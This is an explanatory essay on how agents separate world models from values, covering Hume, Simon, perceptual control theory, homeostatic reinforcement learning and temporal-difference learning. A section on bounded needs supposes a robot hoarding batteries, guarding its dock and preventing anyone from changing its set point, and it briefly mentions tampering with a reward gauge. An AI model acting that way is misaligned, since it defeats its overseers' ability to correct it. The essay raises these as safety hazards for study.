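# Motivation and perception as separate parts of an agent: how value directs attention, effort and learning

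## Why an agent needs both predictions and values

In artificial intelligence and the behavioural sciences, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them for a purpose. Many designs for artificial agents divide the work between two parts. The world model learns to predict what the agent will observe and what its actions will bring about. The motivational controller assigns value to observations, predictions or plans, and uses that value to direct action, learning and attention (the selection of inputs or internal contents for further processing). The division has roots in eighteenth-century philosophy and the psychology of the 1960s, and versions of it appear in current work on robots and other learning machines.

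Suppose a household robot has a battery, one camera that it can point, a fixed computing budget and a perfect world model. It is wiping the kitchen table and has 12 per cent of its charge left. Driving and wiping each use one percentage point of charge a minute. The table needs ten more minutes, and the charging dock is four minutes away. If the robot finishes the table first, the model predicts that the table will be clean at minute 10 and the battery will run out at minute 12, with the robot halfway to the dock. If it charges first, the model predicts that driving to the dock, charging and driving back will take an hour, and that the table will be clean at minute 70.

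Both forecasts are correct, but the robot can't use them to choose what to do because it lacks a ranking of outcomes. Nothing in the forecasts makes a clean table better than a dirty one, or a dead battery worse than a full one. More detailed forecasts would not supply this ranking.

### The vocabulary and the loop

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by scoring their behaviour, has standard terms for describing an agent and its interaction with the world. An action is whatever the agent does to the world. An observation is the information that comes back, which is usually incomplete. For example, a camera pointed at the table does not show the corridor. A reward is a number, used as a training signal, that measures how good the present moment is. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action based on its situation.

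Single moments are a poor guide to conduct, so the quantity to maximise is a sum over time. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return as the rewards from now on, each shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The value function is the expected return from a given situation under a given policy. An agent normally has to learn it, and the learned forecast is also called the critic.

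Suppose the robot's designer sets a reward of 5 for a finished table and −20 for going flat away from the dock, with γ = 0.99 per minute. Finishing first is then worth 5 × 0.99¹⁰ − 20 × 0.99¹², or about −13.2. Charging first is worth 5 × 0.99⁷⁰, or about 2.5, so it is the better choice. Now suppose someone is at home to carry the robot to its dock, and the designer cuts the penalty to 1. Finishing first is now worth about 3.6 and becomes the better choice, even though the predictions about the battery, the table and the corridor are the same.

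The whole cycle looks like this:

observation → prediction for each possible action → valuation of each prediction → choice → action → new observation

Even very small models can separate predictions from values. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) describes an agent that makes a two-way decision with three separate functions. The first turns the observation into beliefs, the second gives a decision the value 1 if the matching belief is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and the third picks the decision with the highest value. When the values tie, the agent takes decision 0, an arbitrary rule that can't be derived from its beliefs.

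Writers disagree about where reward comes from. Sutton (2022), in *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, formally places the source of reward in the world, because the agent should not control reward directly. Murphy draws an agent that computes reward internally by comparing its state with its goal, although his textbook definition of a decision process has the environment send the reward. For the robot, the choice is partly a matter of convention, because the battery gauge is inside the casing but outside the part that learns. The choice has practical consequences once an agent can tamper with the gauge.

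Sutton also explains why the field prefers a stream of rewards to a simple target state. A target state cannot represent an ongoing goal, such as keeping the battery charged, and it does not specify how to weigh delay against uncertainty.

### Beliefs and desires

*Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), argues that reason discovers which things cause which, but that this discovery does not move anyone who is indifferent to both the cause and the effect. When the prospect of pain or pleasure does move someone, "the impulse arises not from reason, but is only directed by it". Hume held that a passion cannot be false because it is not a copy of anything. In his account, people call a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a mistake about what exists or leads them to choose means that will not work, and even then the fault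 lies in the judgment.

The robot fits this account closely. If its map puts the dock in the wrong room, correcting the map will send the robot somewhere else. But no fact about docks can show that −20 was the wrong number, because −20 is not a claim about anything.

Later philosophers described this difference as one of direction of fit, an idea that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* traces to Elizabeth Anscombe and John Searle. A belief is supposed to fit the world and is false if it doesn't, whereas a desire is satisfied only when the world fits it. The figure "80 per cent charged" could play either role in the robot, depending on how the robot uses it. If the gauge reads 60 and the robot revises the figure, the figure was a prediction. If the robot drives to the dock instead, the figure was a set point, a level at which the robot keeps its charge. Pettit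 (1998), in *Desire*, describes one influential account that likewise characterises desire by the job it does alongside belief, regardless of what it feels like. On that account, we can say that a machine has the function of desire without settling whether it has the feeling.

On Hume's view of people, which Sinhababu defends in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, action needs only a desire and a belief about means. Kant, by contrast, thought that merely judging an act to be right could motivate someone to do it, as Holton (2009) notes in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*. The dispute matters less for a robot whose designer wrote the reward by hand, because Hume's view describes how the robot was built, whether or not it is true of people.

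Hume warned that some desires are so calm that people mistake them for reason, and the warning also applies to artificial agents. A route planner that always returns the shortest path looks like pure calculation, but someone built in a preference for short paths.

### Simon's serial processor

Hume's argument shows that choice needs a source of value, but not why value should control what an agent looks at or thinks about. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gave a reason in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967). He was replying to the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had complained in 1963 that computer programs, unlike people, think without emotion and pursue one motive at a time. Simon argued that a fairly simple machine could overcome both limits, and worked out what it would require.

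Simon argues that the human nervous system is basically a serial processor that can work on only a few items, perhaps seven, in a tenth of a second. Because it also serves a body with many needs, it must be able to stop one task and turn to another. A task can end when the system reaches the goal, gets close enough, runs out of time, or exhausts a set of methods. Other goals can then wait in a queue, provided that the needs together take up only a small share of the available time and each goal enters the queue well before it becomes critical. Hunger, for example, has to begin early enough for the body's stores to last through the expected search for food.

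That would be enough in a mild environment, but in a harsher one some needs have deadlines, so Simon adds an interrupt system. Some monitoring must run almost continuously alongside the main task and be able to interrupt it. For bodily needs, he proposes a drive level that rises with the hours of deprivation, faster where the body stores less, and a threshold at which the need becomes urgent and interrupts the task. Sudden noises and alarming memories can also interrupt it. Simon identifies much of what people call emotion with this interrupt system.

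An interrupt at 6 per cent charge would leave the robot enough for the four-minute drive to the dock, plus two percentage points in case a door is closed. The robot would wipe for six minutes, stop with four minutes of work left, and reach the dock. It would avoid a flat battery without computing any returns. The rule is crude because it fires at 6 per cent even when someone is home to help, but it takes almost no computation.

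Simon goes on to define motivation as "that which controls attention at any given time". He concludes that motivation affects what an animal learns by directing its attention, and that given attention and knowledge of results, learning needs no reward or punishment. A hungry rat running a maze for food can learn where it will get a shock, because the shock interrupts the search. A hungrier rat should be harder to interrupt and so should learn less about the shock. Simon was fitting his theory to reviews of existing experiments and reported no new ones.

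The argument may still hold for modern hardware, which runs thousands of operations in parallel. Simon argued that parallel parts that depend on one another need a coordinator, which will itself work serially. This is plausible but unproven. The robot is a simpler example. It has one camera and one set of wheels, so it cannot wipe the table while it drives to the dock, however many processors it has.

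This tradition is in some tension with reinforcement learning. *A proposal for a study of motive processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) builds on Simon and insists that people have several independent motives, with no top goal from which the others derive. The return formula, by contrast, adds everything into one number. A designer can always write such a sum for the robot, but must then decide how many clean tables would make up for a flat battery. A queue with interrupts leaves that trade-off unstated, though its thresholds still imply something about it.

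### What engineers gain from the split

The most obvious benefit of separating predictions from values is that the agent can use one model for many goals. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes the agent's problem using the same rules for how an environment changes in every task, with a separate reward function for each task. If the robot learns that the kitchen door sticks and that carpet drains the battery, it can use both facts for wiping, fetching and charging. In Murphy's simpler, goal-conditioned version, the reward is 1 when the agent reaches the goal state and 0 otherwise, so a new errand changes only the goal state.

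Values can also change while the facts stay the same. DeepMind (2020) illustrated this with a walk from home to the office past a park and two cafés, where each café has separate scores for coffee and food. An agent that stores the map and the scores can plan a new route on the day its user gives up coffee. If it had stored only a single learned value for each turning, it would have to relearn those values, because they include the coffee scores. However, a map takes considerably more to represent than a list of values, and the quality of the agent's plans is limited by the accuracy of its model.

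An agent also needs values because its time and computation are limited. If the robot has five possible actions at each step, there are 9,765,625 possible ten-step plans. A world model could in principle predict the outcome of every plan, but the robot can't check them all with limited resources, and the model has no rule for choosing which to try. The camera poses the same problem, because the robot learns nothing new about the corridor while it is looking at the table. The agent therefore needs a way to rank its options before it has examined them all. In Sutton's account, the value function helps by giving a quick assessment "like an intuition" that the agent can use without repeating the reasoning behind it.

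Choosing the best action can take a lot of computation even when an agent has a complete model and a complete reward function. Murphy notes that standard methods can compute the best policy from the model and reward function if there are few enough situations and actions and the agent can see its situation fully. He calls the exact computation "wildly intractable" for an agent that sees only part of the world.

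Some agents don't need separate predictions and values. In *There Is No Agency Without Attention*, Bello and Bridewell (2017) give the examples of thermostats and cruise control, which work on a fixed list of variables with fixed preferences and need no attention. They contrast these with a deer that thirst draws to a stream and the smell of a bear drives towards the forest. What she does depends partly on what catches her attention. In robotics, Rodney Brooks argued that building explicit world models slowed robots down. Yang (2023), in *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics*, describes the robots that followed from this approach. They had layers of simple behaviours, with obstacle avoidance and battery charging among the most basic, and usually a fixed order of priority. Such a robot might keep itself charged for years, but its priorities are built in, which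 becomes a problem when someone wants to change them.

### Separate functions and separate modules

Prediction and valuation can be separate in two senses, and later arguments depend on which one is meant. They are separate functions if they are different jobs, so we can assess how well an agent does each. They are separate modules if different physical or software parts do them, so an engineer can inspect, retrain or replace one part without changing the other.

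A single module can perform several of an agent's functions. Sutton's common model of an agent has four components (perception, policy, value function and a model of transitions), though he concedes that a single agent rarely has all four in developed form. He says that when one network learns perception and policy together, both functions are generally still identifiable. Yang's table of 18 cognitive architectures (general blueprints for a mind) lists perception and attention for all 18 but motivation for only eight. The other ten must still select what to do next, presumably through rules that aren't labelled as motives. Zhu goes further and treats a policy as a prediction of actions. A single network that learns how actions and future observations go together can then both predict what an action will lead to and choose what to do now.

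Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, gave the point a mathematical form. They start from an environment with states, actions and transition probabilities but no reward function, which shows at least that the factual half of the problem can stand alone on paper. They then consider any agent that achieves a wide range of goals nearly as often as the best possible agent would. Give it a goal that it can meet in either of two incompatible ways, and its first action indicates which way has the better odds. With enough such questions, an outsider can work out the transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. For an agent at least 1 − δ times as successful as the best one, on goals of up to n steps, the error in estimating a probability P is at most

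√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For an event with even odds and an agent 90 per cent as good as the best, that comes to about 0.24 when n is 11 and 0.07 when n is 101. The proof assumes a finite environment that the agent observes fully. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partially observed environments. The result does not cover agents that optimise only for the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent, even an optimal one, reveal nothing useful about the transitions.

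So a robot trained end to end, with no component designed as a world model, would still contain the information of one if it were good enough at long errands. The theorem does not show where in the network this information is, or that the robot's values are stored separately from it. An engineer who wanted to raise the penalty for a flat battery might have no single number to change, and might have to retrain the robot.

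## How needs and set points produce reward

So far, the household robot's designer has chosen its rewards, which are 5 for a finished table and −20 for a flat battery. Nobody chooses an animal's rewards, yet a meal is worth more to it when it is hungry than when it is full. One explanation is based on set points, such as the temperature or blood-sugar level at which a body works best. If an event moves the body towards a set point, it is good for the body, and the size of the move measures how good. Engineers can use the same rule to calculate an artificial agent's rewards from its needs. Some safety researchers favour this approach because an agent can have enough of something it needs.

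### Correcting an error

The simplest way to hold a quantity at a set point is negative feedback. A controller compares the perceived value p with the set point, which control engineers call the reference, r. It calculates the error, e = r − p, and changes its output to reduce the error.

Suppose the robot should drive at 20 centimetres a second, and it rolls onto a carpet that slows it by 5. At each step, its speed controller raises the motor output by half the remaining error.

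| Step | Motor output | Speed (p) | Error (r − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| 1 | 22.5 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 23.75 | 18.75 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 24.375 | 19.375 | 0.625 |

After n steps the error is 5 × 0.5ⁿ, and the motor output approaches 25, which exactly cancels the drag. The controller does this without a carpet sensor or a forecast. The strength of the correction matters, though, because correcting a fraction k of the error multiplies the error by 1 − k at each step. With k = 1.5 the error runs 5, −2.5, 1.25 and still shrinks toward zero. With k = 2 the robot's speed alternates between 15 and 25 indefinitely, and with k above 2 the swings grow.

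### A hierarchy of loops

William Powers, a control engineer who worked with feedback devices during and after the Second World War, based a theory of behaviour on such loops. According to his perceptual control theory, people and animals act to keep certain perceptions at their reference values, making whatever movements that requires at the time. Mansell and Carey (2015), in *A perceptual control revolution?*, give the example of someone controlling how bright the light looks. The person's pupils may narrow, but turning away, walking into the shade or putting on sunglasses would also make the light look dimmer.

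Powers published tests of the idea in 1978. Participants used a joystick to keep a cursor still, or moving at a chosen speed, while a computer pushed it at random. Their hand movements correlated closely with the pushes but little with the cursor's position. The weak correlation with position is hard to explain if the position was a stimulus and the movement a response to it. The robot on the carpet shows the same pattern: its speed stays near 20 on every surface while its motor output changes with the drag.

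An outsider can therefore find out what an agent is controlling by disturbing one quantity at a time and seeing which disturbances the agent counteracts. This is Powers's test, and it recovers a set point without looking inside the agent, much as Richens and colleagues' theorem recovers an agent's model of the world from its choices.

In the full theory the loops form a hierarchy, and the output of a higher loop sets the reference of the loop below. A higher loop in the robot might control distance from the dock by setting the speed reference to 20 in the corridor and 5 near the dock, while the speed loop corrects for carpets in both places. Sometimes two higher loops set conflicting references for the same lower loop, as when a child wants both to explore and to stay close to safety. Powers proposed that reorganisation then changes the higher loops by trial and error until control returns.

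In one of the supporting models, the psychologist Richard Marken simulated baseball fielders who control two things, the ball's sideways position on the retina and its speed there. The simulated fielders got to the right place without using the physics of flight or predicting the ball's path. So at least one skill that seems to require a world model doesn't need one, provided someone has found the right two perceptions to control.

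That proviso points to a weakness in the theory. A hierarchy explains each lower reference by the loop above it, which leaves the references at the top unexplained. Reorganisation gives a reason for the loops to change when control fails, but leaves open which references an organism will end up with. Mansell and Carey, both advocates of the theory, think other authors have largely answered its critics. In *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), the computational neuroscientists Keramati and Gutkin argue that feedback models of animal needs in general have a related problem, because they take for granted that the animal knows which action will fix which deficit. The robot cannot tell from an error of 40 points of charge that there is a dock, let alone that the dock is behind the kitchen door.

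### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin's solution was to let the set points produce rewards, and to leave the search for actions to reinforcement learning. They took the basic idea from Clark Hull, a psychologist who proposed in 1943 that an outcome is rewarding because it reduces a drive. In their version, the agent's internal state is a list of quantities, h₁ to h_N, each with a set point h*ᵢ. The drive D measures how far the whole list is from its set points, and the reward is the amount by which an outcome lowers it:

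D = ( Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

reward = D before − D after

The theorist or designer chooses n and m. When both are 2, the drive is ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance.

Suppose the robot measures its charge and its supply of cleaning fluid on ten-point scales, each with a set point of 8. It has 4 points of charge and 5 of fluid, so its deficits are 4 and 3 and its drive is √(4² + 3²) = 5. Charging to 7 cuts the charge deficit to 1 and the drive to √(1² + 3²), or about 3.16, so the robot earns a reward of about 1.84. If the fluid had been at its set point, the same three points of charge would have cut the drive from 4 to 1 and earned a reward of 3. Another three points would then take the charge to 10, two above its set point. The drive would rise from 1 to 2, for a reward of −1.

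So a point of charge has no fixed value. Keramati and Gutkin cite many experiments in which one need lowers the value of whatever satisfies another. Thirst, for instance, impairs animals' responses for food, and hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. Their theory also assigns negative reward to overshooting a set point, unlike simpler models that multiply the size of an outcome by the level of deprivation. In those models, a bigger meal is always better for a hungry animal.

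Some other effects require a more sharply curved drive, with n greater than m and m greater than 1. If n = 4 and m = 2, a single deficit of d gives a drive of d². One point of charge is then worth 7 to a robot with a deficit of 4 (16 − 9), but only 1 to a robot with a deficit of 1. The same curve makes the robot averse to risk. If its deficit is 4, two certain points of charge give a reward of 12, while an even chance of four points or none gives 8 on average. With a Euclidean drive and a single need, both options are worth 2. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) simulated an agent that could stay in either of two compartments with the same average supply of energy. The agent learned to prefer the compartment with the steadier supply.

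Any reinforcement learning algorithm, including temporal-difference learning, can learn from this reward. But the agent has to treat its internal state as part of its situation, because how much the same dock is worth depends on that state. With 11 levels of charge, 11 levels of fluid and 50 locations, the robot faces 6,050 situations instead of 50.

The formula still depends on the designer's judgment. Measuring the fluid on a twenty-point scale would double its deficit and give it more weight, so the choice of units partly determines how much charge makes up for missing fluid. The designer also has to choose the robot's set points, which Keramati and Gutkin suggest evolution supplies in animals. Given a handful of such settings, the theory defines a reward for every outcome in every internal state. It covers only the needs that a body regulates, and Keramati and Gutkin leave social rewards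 and the appeal of novelty as an open problem.

### Rewards based on an estimate

Most of food's effects on the body come long after the animal has swallowed it, too late to teach the animal which action produced the food. Keramati and Gutkin therefore propose that the brain uses taste and other sensations to estimate what the food will do, and calculates reward from that estimate. Their proposal also answers an old objection to Hull's drive-reduction theory. Rats quickly learn to run down an alley to drink milk, but not to have the same milk delivered straight into the stomach, although both reduce hunger.

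If reward depends on an estimate, errors in the estimate cause errors in the reward. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals seek saccharin, which contains no energy, because its taste leads them to overestimate how much it will meet their need for energy. A robot whose battery gauge read too low would similarly keep charging past its set point.

A bonus unrelated to need causes a less obvious fault because it can act like a higher set point. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a constant T to the reward for each portion of very palatable food. With a squared drive and portions of size K, they show that this is equivalent to raising the set point by T/(2K). A designer who gave the robot a bonus of 2 for every point of charge, to encourage docking, would raise its effective set point from 8 to 9 without changing the setting itself.

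### Why the agent has to discount the future

An agent could collect these rewards without staying near its set points if it could profit from letting a need grow and then satisfying it. Keramati and Gutkin proved that it can't, as long as it discounts future rewards. Write D₀ for the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on for the drive after each step. If the path ends at the set point, where the drive is zero, the discounted sum of rewards rearranges as follows:

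(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, so when γ is below 1, it can increase its total reward only by reducing the last bracket, the discounted sum of its deviations.

With γ = 0.9, a robot whose drive falls from 5 to 2 and then to 0 receives a total discounted reward of 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.8. If its drive instead rises from 5 to 6 and then falls to 0, it receives −1 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.4. With γ = 1, both routes give 5, because the later fall cancels the rise. An agent that did not discount would therefore have no preference between a steady life and a string of near-disasters if both ended at the same drive.

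Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason why animals discount the future, but the argument depends on defining reward as a change in drive. A designer could instead subtract the current drive from the robot's reward at every step. The robot would then gain by staying near its set points over any fixed period, even with γ = 1. The condition about where the path ends isn't needed for an endless run with bounded drive, because discounting shrinks the leftover term to zero.

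The proof applies to the best policy, but an agent that learns by trial and error has to survive long enough to find it. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent started 30 units from its set point without knowing which actions were good, and could move one unit up or down at a time. In a million trials, it never strayed more than 40 units from the set point. They conclude that animals could learn to avoid fatal states without visiting them. However, when they ran 100,000 such agents for 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61 units, so the conclusion holds only if the fatal states are further out than that. The robot's battery is flat at 8 points below its set point, so the robot can stray much less while it learns.

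### Acting before the need arises

A plain feedback loop does nothing until there is an error, but animals often act sooner. They eat before their stores run down, and they shiver at a signal that cold is coming, even though this raises their temperature above normal. Homeostatic reinforcement learning can reproduce such behaviour because it adds up drive over time.

Keramati and Gutkin analyzed the shivering case mathematically. Suppose the cold will lower an animal's temperature by 2 degrees one step after the signal, and the temperature returns to normal a step later. An animal that does nothing is at its normal temperature for one step and then 2 degrees below it. If it shivers enough to gain 1 degree, it is 1 degree above normal and then 1 degree below. If drive is the squared deviation from normal and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the discounted drives add up to 3.96 without shivering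 and 1.99 with it. They found that, in general, the best amount of shivering offsets half of the coming drop when γ is just under 1. When γ is exactly 1, the total reward is zero for any amount of shivering.

The shape of the drive matters as much as the discounting. If the drive were simply the distance from the set point, the two sums would be 1.98 and 1.99, and waiting for the cold would be slightly better. With the drive used here, shivering early is better because two small deviations are less bad than one large one.

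Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, simulate an animal that learns to shiver before the cold arrives. A bell warns the animal of cold, and it can choose whether to shiver. At first its temperature keeps falling below the optimum of about 35.5 degrees. With experience, it starts to shiver at the bell, but not when nothing is happening, and the early rise in temperature offsets the drop that follows.

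Experiments on rats showed a similar effect with ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Each day the rats received a cue and then an injection of ethanol. Their temperature dropped significantly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced the learned tolerance and the later overshoot with simulated agents. They built the model with such results in mind, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful new prediction would be. One of their new predictions is that an animal can learn to press a lever for warmth when a cue signals cold, whereas a rival theory treats anticipatory responses as reflexes.

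### Needs that interact, and other agents' needs

When needs affect one another, returning directly to a set point can be the wrong response. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of fever. An infection triggers immune signals that raise body temperature, and the heat helps the body clear the infection. The temperature error grows for a while so that the total error over time can fall. A separate loop that corrected temperature as fast as possible would suppress the fever.

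A need can also belong to another agent. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, simulated two agents whose energy was either high or low. At each step, high energy had a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low. Only one agent, the possessor, had food, and at each step it could either eat or pass food to its partner. If either agent stayed low for ten steps in a row, the run ended.

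Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of possessor. The first regulated only its own energy, and the second could also observe its partner's energy. Both rarely passed food, and their runs stayed short. The third could not observe the partner, but half of the partner's drive counted towards its own:

D = D_possessor + 0.5 × D_partner

This possessor passed food often, whether or not the partner needed it. A fourth possessor, with both the observation and the coupling, passed it more selectively. In a later experiment, the possessor had to carry food along a row of positions and infer its partner's energy from outward signs, using what it had learned about its own. Pairs survived for about 350 steps when the possessor had only the information, about 2,150 with only the coupling, and up to 2,800 with both.

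Knowing about the partner's need made no difference until that need became part of the possessor's own drive. This fits Hume's view that reason alone does not motivate action. The agents did learn their strategies, and Yoshida and Man describe the sharing as emergent, but they supplied the concern for the partner themselves when they wrote the 0.5 into the formula. Their analysis of the first task shows that a possessor without coupling does best by always eating.

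An agent can handle several needs with separate sub-agents instead of adding all the drives together. Yoshida and colleagues cite work by Dulberg and colleagues in which each sub-agent learns to satisfy one need, and the sub-agents then compete over what to do next. The results suggest that this improves efficiency in complex environments. This design is also closer than adding the drives together to Beaudoin and Sloman's picture of independent motives with no top goal.

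### Whether bounded needs make agents safer

The robot loses reward if it charges beyond 8 points, but a robot that earns 5 for every clean table always has a reason to look for another. The "paperclip maximiser", an imagined AI that sacrifices everything else to make as many paperclips as possible, has the second kind of goal. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, summarises a separate essay in which Pihlakas argues for goals with a best range, like the charging goal, because they lower the stakes of each objective and so weaken the incentive for extreme behaviour.

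Engineers can train agents to aim for a target instead of a maximum. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) treats homeostatic regulation as the problem of keeping an agent's returns near a target. The method gives the agent a running total of its past rewards, because it can't aim for a particular total without knowing how much it already has. In the video game Pong, a single trained agent could reach different scores that the researchers specified.

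*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) gave two language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, simple tasks in which they had to keep needs close to a described target. At each of 100 steps, the model received the current levels, its latest rewards and the full history, and replied with the amounts it would consume. Each model did every task ten times. With a single need, which drifted at random by between −5 and +3 a step, both models mostly stayed close to the target. With two independent needs, both often began well and then consumed far too much for one of the needs.

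In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both needs roughly on target for about 40 steps, then began to overconsume for the second need and finished 227 units above its target. In another, it raised its consumption by five units at a time, with a few interruptions, and by step 99 it was consuming 325 units and was nearly 11,000 above target. Overconsuming reduced its total reward. Each unit consumed earned 1 point, but once the level was more than 10 units from the target, each unit of deviation subtracted 10 points. At step 99, the model gained 325 points for consuming and lost almost 110,000 for the excess.

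In a separate task, the model could divide up to ten units between two goals at each step. Both goals had diminishing returns and no upper limit. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku split the units fairly evenly at first, then gave all ten to the first goal from step 11 to the end. An explicit hint about balancing improved the results, but some runs still failed.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to those of a runaway optimiser, but they allow for other explanations, such as the models imitating their own recent answers. The steps of five fit that explanation well, because a system trained to continue text might easily continue the sequence 15, 20, 25. They found the patterns by reading the logs and give no failure rates. Much stronger models have since replaced the two they tested. Their experiment is good evidence that stating a limit in a prompt may not be enough to enforce it. It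 is much weaker evidence about agents that learn from a drive function, because neither model was trained on the task's rewards.

Training agents on bounded rewards would be a more direct test. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) provides simple grid environments with similar balancing problems. Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that early comparisons in these environments may point to some weaknesses shared by language models and standard reinforcement learning agents.

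Even an agent that pursued its set points perfectly might go to extremes to protect them. A set point limits how much charge the robot should have, but it doesn't limit how certain the robot should be of having it. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each day that a power cut will leave the robot flat, 8 points below its set point. Power cuts then add 0.08 a day to its expected deviation. If each spare battery in the cupboard cuts the chance to a tenth, the first reduces the expected deviation by 0.072 a day, the second by 0.0072 and the third by 0.00072. Every further spare still helps a little, and none counts as excess charge, because the spares are in the cupboard. By the same reasoning, the robot would gain from guarding the dock or preventing anyone from changing its set point.

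These gains shrink quickly, however, which is an advantage over an open-ended goal. If each spare battery carried a penalty of 0.001 a day in reward, the robot would stop after two. The robot that earns 5 per table would keep going until the penalty for another table reached 5. A small penalty is therefore enough to restrain a robot with bounded needs, but the designer still has to include it. If the designer forgets to penalize guarding the dock, the set point alone will not stop the robot from doing it.

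## How an agent learns to forecast value

A set point can make charging rewarding, but the robot gets that reward only when it reaches the dock. In the hallway, turning towards the dock brings no more immediate reward than turning towards the window. Under Keramati and Gutkin's formula, the trip brings slightly negative rewards, because driving uses charge and increases the deficit. A robot that judged each step by its immediate reward would have no reason to set out.

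The robot needs to forecast the reward at the dock while it is still in the hallway. Learning to do this is hard because the robot can't tell from the reward which of its earlier steps earned it. Researchers call this the temporal credit assignment problem. *Information uncertainty influences learning strategy from sequentially delayed rewards* gives the example of a cook whose guest says "great dinner!" The cook wants to repeat the success but can't tell which part of the meal caused it.

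### Learning from the next forecast

The robot could wait until the end of each trip and then correct every forecast it had made on the way. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s, corrects each forecast one step later by comparing it with the next forecast:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

new V(now) = V(now) + αδ

Here V is the forecast of future reward from a situation, r is the reward for the step, and γ is the discount factor. The learning rate α is the fraction of the error that the agent corrects each time. The prediction error δ is positive when things go better than forecast and negative when they go worse. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) explain in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* that if the forecast suddenly rises, and the rise was predictable, the earlier forecast was too low.

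Suppose the robot drives from the hallway to the dock and starts charging, which earns a reward of 2. Both forecasts start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and there is no discount (γ = 1).

| Pass | Error on leaving the hallway | Hallway's value | Error on charging | Dock's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.75 |

On the first pass, the dock's value is still 0 when the robot leaves the hallway, so the hallway's value doesn't change. Charging then gives the robot a reward of 2 when it had forecast 0, so the dock's value rises halfway, to 1. On the second pass, the hallway's value moves halfway towards 1, although the robot has never received a reward there. With more passes, both values approach 2.

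After long training, charging causes no error because the reward is exactly as forecast. If someone has unplugged the dock, the error is −2. If someone carries the robot from a room where it forecasts no reward to the hallway, the error is +2, before any charging. The positive error has moved from the reward to the earliest sign that the reward is coming.

The robot can now find its way by turning towards whichever place has the higher forecast value. Because this learned forecast now guides its actions, safety researchers worry about cases where the forecast does not match the reward.

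### A predictor that trains on its own output

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who builds theories of how the brain works, has proposed a circuit that learns long-range forecasts and is built from a very simple part, which he calls a short-term predictor. The predictor receives many context signals, such as sights, thoughts and plans, and learns to output the value that another signal will have a fraction of a second later. For example, a golfer hears "Fore!" and half a second later a ball hits him in the face. After a few such accidents, he flinches at the shout. The later signal is what the predictor should have output, so it is more informative than a reward, which only scores the output.

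Byrnes builds a long-term predictor by adding a switch to a short-term one. Built-in circuitry, which he places in the hypothalamus and brainstem, uses the switch to choose the predictor's training target. For example, a predictor might control the production of digestive enzymes. When food is in the mouth and there are too few enzymes, the circuitry sends its own signal to make more, and this signal serves as ground truth for training the predictor. Byrnes calls this override mode. Most of the time, the circuitry has no evidence that enzyme production is too high or too low. It then passes on the predictor's output, both as the command to the body and as the predictor's training target. This is defer-to-predictor mode.

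Override mode trains the predictor to anticipate the override. For example, if the output was 4 just before a ground truth of 10 arrived, learning raises the output for that context.

Defer-to-predictor mode trains the output to stay steady. While the output is constant, it matches its own target and the predictor learns nothing. When new information changes the output, the new output becomes the target for the old one, so earlier forecasts move towards later ones. Any constant output would produce no error in this mode, so the predictor needs overrides to learn which constant is right. Together, the two modes train the predictor to output the value of the next override, however far away it is. If the override varies unpredictably, the predictor learns its average.

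Byrnes thinks one such predictor forecasts valence, his term for a signal of how good the current thought or plan is overall. He imagines being cold downstairs and thinking of a cosy sweater in his bedroom. The walk takes 30 seconds, and nothing pleasant happens on the way. When he puts the sweater on, built-in circuits for warmth and touch override the forecast with a positive signal. On later occasions, the forecast is already positive when he thinks of the sweater, and it stays positive on the stairs, so he keeps walking.

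In defer-to-predictor mode, a forecast can make itself come true. Someone holding a cracker expects to salivate, and the expectation causes the salivation. Byrnes's positive forecast keeps him climbing the stairs until he reaches the sweater, which confirms the forecast. The same mechanism can also keep a wrong forecast from being corrected. If his forecast had been wrongly negative, he would have turned back and never found out that it was wrong.

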